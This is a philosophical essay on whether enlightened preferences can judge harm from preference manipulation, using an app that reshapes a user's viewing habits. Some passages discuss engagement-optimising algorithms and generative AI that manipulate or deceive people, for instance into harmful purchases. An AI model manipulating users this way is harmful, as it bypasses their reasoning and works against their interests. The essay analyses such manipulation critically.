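# Enlightened preferences as a standard for judging harm from preference manipulation

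## Manipulation, harm and three kinds of preference

Enlightened preferences are the preferences a person would hold with full relevant information and after careful reflection. Philosophers turn to them when someone's actual wishes look like a poor guide to how well her life is going, for example because she has a fact wrong or because what she wants will defeat her own aims. The problem is harder when an outside influence has changed the wishes themselves. Advertisers, partners and software can all alter what people want, and someone whose wants have shifted far enough will be content with the result. Her choices will look free, and she will speak well of them. One proposal is to judge such cases by how far the influence has moved her actual preferences from her enlightened ones.

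Suppose that in January Ana watches about twenty minutes of cooking videos each evening on an app that ranks clips by how long they are likely to keep her watching. By July she watches two hours of angry political clips a night, and she says she likes it. Nobody has lied to her, and she can close the app whenever she wants. Whether the feed harmed her depends on whose standard we use. It could be that of Ana in January, Ana in July, an Ana who knows more than either of them, or somebody else with a theory of what is good for people.

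### Manipulation and persuasion

Persuasion here means changing someone's mind by giving her reasons. If a friend tells Ana that her city council will soon vote on rents, and she starts following politics because of it, he has persuaded her. He would have coerced her if he had instead threatened to throw her out of a shared flat unless she followed politics. Writers on manipulation usually distinguish it from both persuasion and coercion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains, but they disagree about how to define it. For judging harm, it is enough to define preference manipulation as influence that changes what a person wants by means other than giving her good reasons.

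Philosophers have described several such routes. On one view, the influence bypasses the person's reasoning, or at least her conscious attention, as when clips that play automatically slowly build a habit. On another, manipulation is a kind of trickery that leaves the target with a false belief, a misplaced emotion or too much attention on the wrong thing. A feed could do this by showing rare outrages so often that they seem routine. A third view is that manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging, and a stream of notifications comes close to that. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a description broad enough to cover most of these views, writing that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals."

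Appeals to strong feeling aren't always manipulative. Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a workshop draft, tests definitions of manipulation against pairs of nearly identical cases. In one case, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, and her father tells her all weekend that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels. In the other, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and her father tells her all weekend that it was wrong and that she should return it. She feels guilty and returns it. Her father makes her feel guilty in both cases, but Barnhill counts only the first as manipulation. Adapting an idea from the philosopher Robert Noggle, she argues that manipulation makes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. Guilt is an appropriate response to having embezzled money, but not to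 going on holiday. By the same reasoning, the anger in Ana's clips is little evidence of manipulation until we know what she is angry about and whether it deserves that much anger.

Writers on manipulation disagree about whether it has to be hidden. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) treat covertness as one way to tell manipulation from persuasion, since a person who is unaware of an influence can neither consent to it nor resist it. Barnhill objects to making covertness a requirement, because Janice may see what her father is doing and still feel guilty. Ana's case falls in between, since she knows that the app recommends clips but very likely doesn't know what it ranks them by.

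Requiring intent causes more trouble, because probably nobody at the company had heard of Ana or wanted her to become angry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out variations of content and interface and keeps those that increase a target behaviour, such as engagement. This process may well settle on influences that people would call manipulation if a human had chosen them. One can respond by dropping the requirement of intent, or by keeping it and denying that the algorithm manipulates anyone. The philosopher Michael Klenk offers a compromise, on which a manipulator is careless about whether an influence shows its target any reasons. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises the same difficulty for definitions based on trickery, which suit a fraudster who uses AI to write phishing emails much better than a system whose manipulative effects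 nobody intended. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, concludes that a definition for AI should rest as far as possible on effects on people, since a system that talks customers into a harmful purchase is dangerous whatever goes on inside it. That seems right for Ana's question, because the effect on her evenings is the same whether or not anyone intended it.

Finding that she was manipulated would not settle whether she was harmed. In another of Barnhill's cases, a stubborn patient refuses his heart medicine, and a nurse gets him to take it by flirtatiously asking whether he is going to make her beg. Barnhill calls this manipulation, and it lowers the patient's risk of a second heart attack. The nurse may have wronged him, but it is hard to say that she left him worse off. Manipulation concerns how an influence works, so harm needs a separate definition.

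### Harm as a comparison

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe the counterfactual account of harm as the most widely accepted. In the formulation Carlson (2018) gives as standard, an event harms a person overall exactly when she would have been better off, on balance, without it, and benefits her when she would have been worse off.

The comparison is therefore between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Ana's life in January matters only as evidence of what would have happened. It is easy to compare January with July instead, because those are the two states anyone can observe. Carroll and colleagues warn against using a person's initial state as the baseline for judging AI systems, because people change without being manipulated and many changes are good for them, as when a news recommender keeps someone informed. Ana might have tired of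 cooking videos by spring. If an election was coming, she might have drifted towards politics on her own, perhaps in a calmer form.

Judging harm also requires a baseline, which is the situation without the influence. Richens and colleagues use a chosen default as the baseline instead of doing nothing. For a medicine the natural default is a placebo, and for a negligent medical decision it is standard clinical practice. Ana's default could be the same app showing only the channels she follows, or no app at all. It could also be a rival app that ranks clips in the same way, in which case she might be much as she is now.

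Even with the baseline settled, "better off" still needs a definition. A common one is that a person is better off the more she gets what she prefers.

### Revealed, stated and enlightened preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) characterises preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They compare things from someone's point of view, as when Ana prefers one sort of evening to another. This distinguishes them from facts about what is better in general and from likings, which concern only one thing. Hausman's *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024) defends a stricter reading for economics, on which a preference is also total, meaning that it ranks the options by everything the person considers relevant. On that reading, Ana could enjoy the clips more than the cooking videos and still prefer the cooking videos, say because she loses sleep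 watching the clips. There are different kinds of evidence for what someone prefers in this sense.

Revealed preferences are the ones an observer infers from what a person chooses or does. In the simplest construction, an option X counts as at least as good as Y for someone if she ever chose X from a set that also contained Y. If she also chose Y when X was available, she is indifferent between them; otherwise she strictly prefers X. In July, Ana watches political clips although cooking videos are a tap away, so she counts as preferring politics. But if an observer pools the whole half-year, she counts as indifferent, because she earlier chose cooking when politics was available. That is an odd description of someone who was never undecided between them. The observer can avoid it by dating the preferences, which gives one ranking for January and another for July, but Ana's choices don't determine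 which ranking should be used to judge the feed.

Stated preferences are what a person reports when asked. Ana's "I like it" strictly expresses a liking, not a preference, but we can take her to mean that she likes these evenings better than her old ones. Her answer favours the clips whether we treat it as one more piece of behaviour or as a report from the only person with direct access to her mind. Many people in her position would say they wish they watched less and go on watching, so their stated and revealed preferences would diverge. Ana's match, so neither her behaviour nor her answer suggests a problem.

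Enlightened preferences are hypothetical. The philosopher Richard Arneson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls them "ideally considered preferences", the ones a person would have after thorough deliberation, calm and clear-headed, with all the pertinent information and no errors of reasoning. (Other writers call them informed, idealised, laundered or true preferences.) For Ana, the pertinent information would include how the app picks its clips, how accurate they are, and what she used to do with the time. Two hours a night for half a year is about 365 hours, compared with about 60 for the old habit. If, after considering all this, she would rather have the cooking videos back, perhaps with a short news programme on Sundays, then her enlightened preference goes against the clips while her revealed and stated preferences favour them. If she would keep the clips, all three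 agree. We can't tell from the story which she would prefer, and the standard doesn't imply that a thoughtful person must dislike political videos.

### Why a changed preference is the hard case

Ordinary deception is easier to judge. Tarsney gives the example of a car maker that advertises a safety award for its vehicle without mentioning that a competitor's vehicle won one from a more credible organisation. Suppose a buyer wants the safest car she can afford. The advertisement changes her beliefs about which car that is but doesn't change what she wants, so we can use her preference to judge whether the advertisement harmed her. If it led her to buy the less safe car, it left her worse off by her own standard, and she would agree once she learned the facts.

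The feed changed the preferences we would have used to judge its effect on Ana. It made her evenings worse by her January preferences, when she preferred cooking, but better by her July preferences. Always using the earlier preferences would treat every change of taste as a loss, even welcome ones, such as coming to enjoy a kind of music that once bored them. But if we use the later preferences, we judge the feed by a standard it helped create, and a feed that reshapes a person's wants thoroughly enough will always leave her satisfied with the outcome.

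Some cases that look like Ana's are closer to the car buyer's. If the clips had falsely convinced her that burglaries in her street had doubled, and she watched to stay safe, her wish for safety would have stayed the same and the problem would be a false belief. The case is hard to the extent that the feed changed what she enjoys and cares about. Some authors doubt that this ever happens. They hold that underlying preferences stay stable while only circumstances and information change. They could say that Ana always had an appetite for political anger and that the feed only discovered it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences gives several kinds of evidence against this view. Models of habit formation and social imitation explain changes in behaviour well, and most adults can remember caring about things they no longer care about. Habit formation fits Ana's six months of nightly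 viewing, though it would be hard for an outsider to tell whether the app created her taste or discovered it.

Enlightened preferences are attractive here because they are Ana's own but are not simply what she wants in either month. Tarsney would call this standard subjective, because it judges an influence by what the person herself would endorse under favourable circumstances. An objective standard depends instead on whether she ends up acting against her real interests, whatever she thinks of them.

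### Benchmarks that do not rest on preferences

Hedonism is the view that pleasure is what makes a life go well. On this view, whether the feed harmed Ana depends on how her days feel. Her remark that she likes the clips is useful evidence, but it can mislead. Anger is often unpleasant even when people seek it out, and the hours after she puts the phone down also count, when she may sleep badly or snap at her flatmate. If her days contain more pleasure and less distress than they would have without the feed, a hedonist will say that it benefited her, even if on reflection she would have wanted something else.

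Defenders of objective lists hold instead that certain things, such as health, friendship, achievement, knowledge and autonomy, are good for a person whether or not she cares about them. On this view, whether Ana was harmed depends partly on what the extra hundred minutes a night replaced. If she gave up dinners with friends and stopped learning to cook, she has lost out on friendship and achievement, though she may have gained some knowledge of politics if the clips are accurate. On a narrower view, which measures welfare by material conditions such as food, shelter and healthcare, her welfare probably hasn't changed, unless she starts losing shifts at work because of the late nights.

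## How enlightened preferences are defined

Because we can't give Ana full information and watch what she comes to want, philosophers define her enlightened preferences through an imagined procedure, called an idealisation, that starts from her actual preferences and ends with the ones she would have. The inputs are the facts she receives and how vividly she grasps them. The operation is the reasoning she then does, for however long. The output could be what the improved Ana wants for herself or what she wants the actual Ana to want, and these can differ. Different choices at each stage have produced quite different definitions.

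### Foreseeing and imagining

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick begins with Hobbes's view that a man calls good whatever he desires. But people desire things they know are bad for them. In Sidgwick's examples, one man drinks champagne that he knows will disagree with him, and another takes revenge although he knows that reconciliation is in his true interest. Sidgwick thinks that both men foresee the bad effects but don't feel them in advance, so their foresight does too little to weaken the desire. He therefore asks what a person would desire if he had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like.

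He adds that the person must believe the thing is within his reach. Prudent people learn to stop longing for perfect health or great wealth when they can't have them, but they don't conclude that health and wealth are worth less. A definition that looked only at the strength of their present desires would miss this. (Later writers call preferences that have shrunk to fit a person's options adaptive preferences.)

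Sidgwick comes closest to the problem of manipulation when he discusses a person's good on the whole rather than single results. He objects to defining this good as whatever the person would seek if he foresaw and imagined all the consequences, and then treating his lack of regret afterwards as proof that he chose well. Some kinds of conduct, Sidgwick argues, change people's desires so that they come to want their lesser good more than their greater. He says we commonly count this among the worst effects of such conduct, and think it even worse for a man if he never wakes from it and dies "a contented pig, when he might have been something better."

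To meet the objection, he fixes the time at which the person judges. A person's future good on the whole is what they would *now* desire if they accurately foresaw and fully imagined all the consequences of every course open to them. Those consequences include changes in their own desires, so they judge these changes before they happen. In January, Ana would have had to imagine being someone who watches two hours of angry clips a night and likes it, and compare that with the other ways her year might have gone. This helps a good deal, but only if we ask in January, because in July the same formula starts from whatever Ana desires by then.

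Sidgwick doubted his own formula, finding it "somewhat paradoxical" to say that people mean anything so elaborate when they talk of someone's good. He admitted that it was intelligible, and he noticed that it consists entirely of facts, actual or hypothetical, with no separate judgement of value. He preferred to say that a person's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason, which brings back a standard of reason. Twentieth-century philosophers who wanted to explain value in terms of psychological fact found the purely factual formula more useful.

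Definitions of enlightened preferences differ in how much the person should know. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), required only available information. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), required all the facts, including undiscovered facts about the person's own psychology. Rosati (1995) calls the move to full information a natural development of Brandt's position, given the fairly obvious objections to requiring less. Suppose a patient wants a medicine that will damage her liver in ten years, and no scientist has found this out. Her desire may pass any test that uses available information, yet it seems strange to say that the medicine is good for her. But no one could carry out a procedure that requires every fact. Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions require only publicly available relevant information and adequate time to deliberate, so someone could in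 principle test them.

Most versions still include vividness. Michael Smith points out in *A Puzzle about Internal Reasons* that Bernard Williams, writing about reasons for action, also gives knowledge and imagination separate roles in correct deliberation. Ana may know that she sleeps badly after the clips and still not have it in mind at ten in the evening.

### Correcting mistakes

In a 1977 essay, reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), the economist John Harsanyi considers which preferences a utilitarian should try to satisfy. He defends a principle of preference autonomy, on which the ultimate criterion of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants and preferences. He also thinks that people sometimes want things that are bad for them. He argues that this makes sense only if what a person is now trying to get conflicts with their own preferences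 at some deeper level.

Harsanyi calls the two levels manifest and true preferences. Manifest preferences are those a person's behaviour shows, so they are close to revealed preferences. They may rest on false beliefs, careless logic, or strong emotions that temporarily hinder rational choice. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

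The condition about state of mind is in tension with Sidgwick's view, because the champagne drinker needs to feel more than he does, while Harsanyi worries about people who feel too much. We can reconcile the two by requiring that the feelings come from the facts of the choice. If Ana imagines how tired she will be on Thursday and dislikes the prospect, that feeling is relevant to what she should do tonight. Anger left over from the previous clip mostly isn't. We can judge these cases by intuition, but they don't give us a rule, and when someone is angry about a real injustice, it is hard to say which state of mind is the right one for choosing.

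Harsanyi also excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility, the total that a utilitarian tries to maximise, even if they are among a person's true preferences. He argues that our obligations to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person could not oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite.

This exclusion concerns what other people owe the malicious person, not whether satisfying his malice is bad for him. Suppose the clips have taught Ana to enjoy watching her opponents humiliated, and that she would still endorse the enjoyment after perfect reflection. Harsanyi would leave it out when adding up the good of society, but his definition of true preferences gives him no reason to say that her life goes worse for it. Railton says explicitly that satisfying cruel or philistine desires might be part of someone's good, though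 he would object to the cruel ones as morally bad and the philistine ones as lacking aesthetic value. Some people may be made in such a way that "not-very-appetizing things" are essential to their flourishing. This seems the better approach for a standard of harm to the person herself, because otherwise the judge's distaste for what she wants could be mistaken for a finding about her welfare.

Harsanyi says what condition the person should be in but not how she would get there. Brandt describes a process, which he calls cognitive psychotherapy. Murphy (1999) quotes his definition of it as the "whole process of confronting desires with relevant information." The person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Velleman (1988) explains that these must include all the available relevant information. Brandt also calls the process value-free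 reflection, since it is meant to rely on facts, without anyone telling the person what she ought to want. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment or result from it, and irrational if it could not survive. Loeb (1995) gives Brandt's shorter description of the treatment as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic."

The therapy mainly targets desires and aversions that a person picked up by association. The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, which is critical of him, mentions two ways of acquiring them in childhood. In contiguity conditioning, two things occur together until one of them evokes the response to the other. In stimulus generalisation, the response spreads to things that resemble the first. For example, a man who was bitten by a terrier at four may have avoided all dogs ever since. Under the therapy, each time he is about to cross the road to avoid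 a dog, he would picture how rarely dogs bite and how placid his neighbour's old labrador is. If the aversion fades, it was irrational, but Brandt has to count it as rational if it survives the full course, however odd it looks to others.

This makes the test causal. We ask whether thinking about the facts would relax the man, not whether they give him a good reason to relax. The critical chapter objects that Brandt has confused conditioning with deliberation, and that his procedure at best separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones. The objection has some force, because repetition might wear away a sensible desire but fail to shift a foolish one that is deeply rooted. In Brandt's favour, nobody applying the test needs a view about which desires are worthy, which is an advantage when the judge might be a regulator or a company. But the test leaves a gap for preference manipulation,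 because desires produced by thorough enough conditioning would pass it.

A stricter operation would also compare desires with each other. According to Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, Michael Smith expands Williams's account of deliberation to include making one's desires systematically justifiable. Suppose Ana wants to be rested for work and also wants clips that keep her awake, and she would keep each desire if she considered it alone with the facts in view. On Smith's account, she would still have to look for a justification that covers both, and might give one up. Hills denies that rational deliberation requires this, and Brandt's test doesn't include it. None of these writers says how long reflection must last, though the length could affect the result, since Ana might change her mind in the second week.

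### From imitation to advice

The simplest approach treats the idealised version of a person as a model to copy, so what is best for the actual person is whatever the idealised version would want for itself. Philosophers call this the exemplar model, or example model.

Michael Smith (1995), in *Internal Reasons*, attacks it with a case adapted from Gary Watson. In Tubert's (2016) retelling, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, a woman suffers a humiliating defeat at squash and is so angry that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would want to walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walks over, she will be unable to stop herself from hitting her opponent. Smith proposes asking the rational version for advice instead. The rational version would take the player's anger into account and want her to leave the court and calm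 down.

The case is about what someone has reason to do, but the same problem arises for what is good for someone. Improving a person removes the defects that gave her some of her needs. A woman who knows everything would not want a library for herself, and one who is never tempted would not want a lock on her drinks cabinet, because they would have no use for them. Philosophers call it the conditional fallacy to infer the actual person's needs from what her ideal counterpart would want for herself.

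Railton had already designed his definition to avoid it, nine years before Smith's paper. He starts with an actual person, A, and imagines an idealized version of him, A+. A+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full knowledge of his own constitution, capacities, circumstances and history and of the laws of nature that bear on them. He also makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances.

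Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. He is homesick but also dehydrated, which he can't tell from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and his dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids, how quickly they would help, and what will happen without them. So he would want himself, in Lonnie's place, to want clear liquids, or at least to act as if he did. What Lonnie-Plus, who isn't thirsty, would order for himself doesn't matter.

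Railton thinks the liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and what is available to drink. Lonnie-Plus would give the advice because of those same facts, so the advice isn't what makes the liquids good for him. Railton compares this with the decay of uranium. A perfectly informed observer might expect a certain rate of decay with a confidence of one fifth, but her confidence follows the objective chance and doesn't produce it. The facts that determine a person's good can also affect how he fares. Tad, another traveller in the same state, happens to want clear liquids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. We can explain the difference by saying that Tad's wants fitted his interests better.

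Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, defends the example model and argues that it can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms. He also argues that tying reasons to advice abandons internalism, the view that a person's reasons must be connected to what could motivate her. This is less of a problem for defining welfare than for defining reasons, since clear liquids would help Lonnie whether or not anything could get him to want them. Railton does want some link to motivation, and he finds it in how we respond to learning the advisor's verdict. If you already wondered whether something was good for you, and you learned that your fully informed self would want you not to want it, your doubt would presumably grow, though it might still be too weak to remove the desire.

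An advisor also has to know which of the person's desires to treat as fixed. Tubert uses Williams's example of someone who wants to drink from a glass that he believes contains gin but actually contains petrol. His desire for that glass depends on his desire for a gin and tonic and on a false belief. Tubert calls such a desire motivated, and the advisor can ignore it because it would disappear under sound reasoning. If the desire for a gin and tonic depends on no other desire, it belongs to the person's circumstances and the advisor must take it into account. On the same view, a craving for pickles can be a reason to eat some. Tubert offers this as an account of reasons, but anyone who uses an advisor to judge welfare has to make a similar distinction. How they make it matters a great deal for tastes that an algorithm has encouraged.

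### Extrapolating a whole population

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea of Railton's advisor from one person to humanity as a whole. He was asking what goal to give an AI powerful enough to reshape the world, and he thought it would be a mistake to program in what people currently believe they want.

LessWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He chooses box A, but you know the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not help him, so you give him what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. This is a simple case of Harsanyi's distinction, in which you correct only one false belief.

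For humanity, the AI would predict what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and had "grown up farther together". According to LessWrong, it would repeat this prediction across humankind and look for the desires that converge. Knowing more is a familiar input, and thinking faster allows more reasoning in the same time. Being more the people we wished we were brings in meta-preferences, or preferences about which preferences to have. If a man wishes he were less jealous, the AI would make the predicted version of him less jealous before working out what he wants, whereas Brandt would first have to see whether the facts could reduce his jealousy.

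The condition that people had "grown up farther together" has no counterpart in Brandt or Railton, who idealise people one at a time. It lets people influence each other while their wishes are being idealised, as they do in real life. That seems reasonable, since much of what anyone values comes from living with others, but someone must then decide which influences count as growing up and which as manipulation.

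Yudkowsky's scheme also produces a different output from Harsanyi's. Harsanyi needed a special rule against malice, while on Yudkowsky's scheme a wish to hurt someone would presumably drop out because the intended victim doesn't share it. Harmless individual tastes would not converge either. Extrapolating the whole population might therefore show that people want feeds that don't mislead them, but it would reveal little about how Ana should spend her evenings. That would require extrapolating Ana herself, and even for one person there are doubts about whether the result would be coherent and what authority it would have over her actual wishes.

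### Ana's evenings under Brandt and Railton

To put Ana through Brandt's procedure in July, we would first collect the available information relevant to her viewing, including what is publicly known about how such apps rank clips, fact-checks of the clips she has watched, her own record of about 365 hours of viewing, and how she slept and what she stopped doing during that time. She would then repeatedly bring these facts to mind, as vividly as she could, at moments when they might make a difference, such as when she reaches for the phone after dinner. Nobody would be allowed to tell her that the clips are trash or that cooking is a better hobby.

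Then we would see what she wanted. Perhaps the clips appealed to her because she associated the opening music with the relief of having finished work, and the appeal fades after three weeks of therapy. Her old interest in cooking might also come back, and that would count as rational, because the therapy can produce rational desires as well as remove irrational ones. Or perhaps she pictures every bad night and every misleading headline and still wants the clips as much as before. Brandt would then have to call her desire rational, even though months of algorithmic selection helped to create it.

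Railton's procedure starts by constructing Ana-Plus, who knows everything in Ana's file and much more, including the company's private ranking formula, whether Ana would have tired of cooking videos anyway, and how Ana would feel after a month without the app. We then ask Ana-Plus what she would want to want if she were in Ana's position, with Ana's job, flatmate, tastes and limited willpower. We don't ask what she would like to watch herself, because she already knows how every clip ends and how to cook every dish.

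Ana-Plus might recommend something other than the clips or the cooking videos. If she can see that Ana never stops after one clip, she might want Ana to delete the app and read a newspaper on Sundays, much as the squash player's advisor sends her off the court. If she can see that Ana could stop after half an hour and would enjoy watching that much, she might recommend that instead. Ana's reasons for watching also matter. On a distinction like Tubert's, if Ana watches only to stay informed about the election and the clips are inaccurate, her desire for them is like the desire for the glass of petrol. If Ana simply enjoys being angry at politicians, Ana-Plus has to treat that enjoyment as part of Ana's situation, though she can still weigh it against lost sleep.

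The two procedures can therefore disagree about Ana, most clearly when her desire is a stubborn habit. Her desire for the clips might survive any amount of vivid reflection, and so count as rational for Brandt, while Ana-Plus would much prefer that she didn't have it and knows that it would die out within a month if she deleted the app. The reverse could also happen. If Ana went through the therapy and spent weeks studying how editors cut the clips to provoke her, she might be unable to enjoy any political video at all. But the actual Ana hasn't done this, and Ana-Plus might be glad for her to keep half an hour of them, especially if she watches with her flatmate and they talk afterwards. The procedures could also disagree because of missing information. If only the company knows that viewers like Ana tend to become more anxious after a year, Ana-Plus takes this into account, but Brandt's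 patient never learns of it.

Changing the date could change both results. In January, Ana would bring different desires to Brandt's therapy, and Railton defines what is good for a person at a given time by facts about her at that time. He says in a footnote that how interests evolve raises issues he can't go into. Ana-Plus could therefore correctly advise Ana to avoid the clips in January and, after her tastes have changed, to keep watching a few of them in July.

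## Whether full information gives one answer, and why it should count

Brandt's therapy and Railton's advisor can give different answers about Ana, and several philosophers think such differences are fundamental. Some doubt that full information and reflection would lead a person to any one set of preferences. Others grant that it might, but ask why anyone should care what an imaginary person wants. Most of these critics were addressing theories of welfare, which have to rank every life a person might lead. To judge whether the feed harmed Ana, we need only compare her year with it to the year she would have had without it. The critics' objections might therefore do little to undermine this narrower judgement, even if they defeat the theories.

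### Different ways of presenting the same facts

We could also describe Ana's 365 hours of viewing as two hours a night, or as about fifteen days and nights without a break. These descriptions are all accurate, but they probably wouldn't move her equally. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, bases an objection on this kind of difference. How much a fact affects someone's desires depends partly on how she represents it to herself, and she can represent any fact accurately in many ways. Nothing about the fact makes one of these ways the right one. So Brandt's instruction to bring the facts vividly to mind doesn't determine what his patient will want afterwards.

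Brandt also limits the therapy to information that could have a specific effect on the patient's desires. If that effect depends on how the information is presented, then presentation also determines which facts belong in the therapy. Ana, for example, might be unmoved by a table of her sleeping hours but troubled by a photograph of herself asleep at her desk.

The best reply is to show her both. A person who has seen the same fact as a number, a picture and a comparison is less swayed by any one of them, and if her preference still changes with whichever she saw last, it was probably too weak to support a verdict. A judgement of harm also concerns only two outcomes, so we can insist that both be presented in the same way. It would be unfair to describe the clips through her worst nights and the cooking videos through the smell of fresh bread. With that precaution, Velleman's objection mostly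 affects close cases. It remains serious for anyone who hopes to measure exactly how much better one outcome is, since the size of a preference is likely to vary with the presentation even when its direction doesn't.

### Whether one mind can compare many lives

In 1994 David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, raised a problem that better presentation can't solve. His argument runs roughly as follows:

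1. To judge how good a life would be for her, a person must know what it is like to live it.
2. For some lives, she can get this knowledge only by living them.
3. A fully informed person would therefore need first-hand experience of all the lives open to her, and would have to compare them from a single point of view.
4. No single point of view can do justice to all of them.

To support the last step, Sobel considers two ways she might gain the experience. On the serial model, she lives one life after another and remembers them all. But some lives depend partly on not knowing the alternatives. A woman who has already been a surgeon and a touring musician can't find out what it is like to grow old in a village without ever having thought of leaving. On the amnesia model, she forgets each life before she begins the next and gets all her memories back at the end. Her earlier lives no longer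 distort her later ones, but each life gave her its own sense of what matters, and she now has to weigh judgments that may conflict. Sobel's diagnosis, quoted by Murphy, is that the limitations we idealise away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value."

*Against utilitarianism*, a post by the pseudonymous writer gwern on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the argument and finds a hidden premise that the informed judge must never make a mistake. Gwern argues that no moral theory could meet that demand. Suppose that a bomb will go off if a certain computer program ever stops running. A utilitarian deciding what to do about the bomb may be unable to work out whether the program will stop, because no method can answer that question for every program. If we let the judge make some mistakes, both models become usable. Stephen Campbell, whose 2006 thesis gwern summarises, has the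 judge compare lives in pairs, with a points system to break ties, and accepts a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa, in a doctoral thesis from the same year, denies that the judge has to adopt a life's outlook to know what that life is like.

Two readers of gwern's post disagree about how much Sobel has shown. One imagines Alice, who spends her only day of life reading a good book, and Bob, who spends his being beaten up by angry baboons. Alice obviously had the better life, so it seems that we can judge lives. The other reader replies that we can also see at a glance that some programs stop, and that this doesn't refute Turing's proof that no method can tell whether every program will. Both seem to be right. Sobel's argument threatens a complete ranking of lives, which would also be impossible if we could make only the easy comparisons, even if there are many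 of them, but judging harm doesn't require a complete ranking.

Ana is also well placed to make her comparison, since she has had both kinds of evening. She has the same job and flat in both, and she went through no great conversion between them. Her memory of January may have faded, and she never found out what cooking videos would have been like in July, but these are ordinary gaps in knowledge. The objection has more force when an influence begins in childhood or lasts for decades. Someone who grew up inside a political movement may have no experience of the life she would otherwise have led.

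According to gwern, Sobel also suggests that the informed judge might go mad from the difficulty of the choices, or find our actual lives so pathetic that it would rather we were dead. That would be awkward for a theory of how well Ana's life is going. It matters less for comparing the two kinds of evening, because an Ana-Plus with such high standards would presumably think poorly of both.

### Whether the informed person is still Ana

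Even if somebody could hold all this knowledge, she might not be the same person afterwards. Rosati considers choices between lives that would make us into different persons, and holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about (Norlin 1995, in a review of her paper). On this view, the advisor's recommendations should count for Ana only if Ana has reason to regard the advisor as speaking for her. But to absorb full information, the advisor would need a memory, an imagination and a range of sympathies that Ana lacks, and acquiring them would probably change what she cared about. The advisor's recommendations could then be those of a well-informed stranger. Railton's advisor takes Ana's circumstances as they are, but that doesn't resolve Rosati's worry, because the altered person still does the wanting.

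Sarch (2010) attacks the starting point of this argument, the claim that something can add to a person's well-being only if she is capable of caring about it. He examines five arguments that Rosati gives for this claim and finds that none succeeds. But few defenders of enlightened preferences gain much from this. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, points out that the tie between a person's good and her own motivations is a large part of what makes these theories attractive. If Ana's good need not engage her at all, she could ask why she should take an interest in it.

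Rosati objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivations, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. In a 1997 master's thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu keeps the tie to the person's motivations by counting those ideals among them. If Ana has always wanted to be hard to provoke, the advisor starts with that wish as well as her taste for the clips, and Ana herself would welcome some of the changes that information brings about.

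Another reply is to idealise less. Murphy suggests, in a passage that gwern quotes, that a theory with a more modest information condition might escape both Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions are modest in this way. After reading all the public information about the app and thinking for two weeks, Ana would still be recognisably the same person, with the same friends and sense of humour.

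Loeb objects to partial idealisation as a definition of welfare because it would make a person's good depend on what the scientists of her day happened to know. If researchers published the first good study of such feeds in September, it would be odd to say that the clips were good for Ana in August and bad for her a month later, though neither she nor the clips had changed. We can avoid this by treating the informed fortnight as evidence of what is good for her, so that the study improves the evidence without changing her good. A theorist who wants a definition still faces Rosati's problem. For a judge deciding about the feed, the view of a well-informed and still recognisable Ana is good evidence, though how good depends on what the feed did to her before she began to reflect.

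### Choosing the procedure

The objections so far concern what happens within an idealisation. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) asks what makes one idealisation the right one. He criticises the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would favour it after some idealising procedure.

He contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" in a particular slot in its software. We could make Clippy much more knowledgeable and check the slot to see whether its goal had stayed the same. People have no such slot. Their wants, habits and principles form a tangle, and the idealisation is supposed to turn the tangle into a coherent set of values. So we can't tell a good procedure from a bad one by checking whether it preserved the person's values, since on this view her values are whatever comes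 out. (Economists have a related "objection from inner rational agents", against assuming that a neatly rational self lies beneath a person's muddled choices. It is among the objections that Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, sets out to answer.)

One of Carlsmith's examples is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. He now thinks that it would brainwash him, but if he read it, he would think that it had shown him something important. The book contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, so it is unclear whether a fully informed version of him should have read it.

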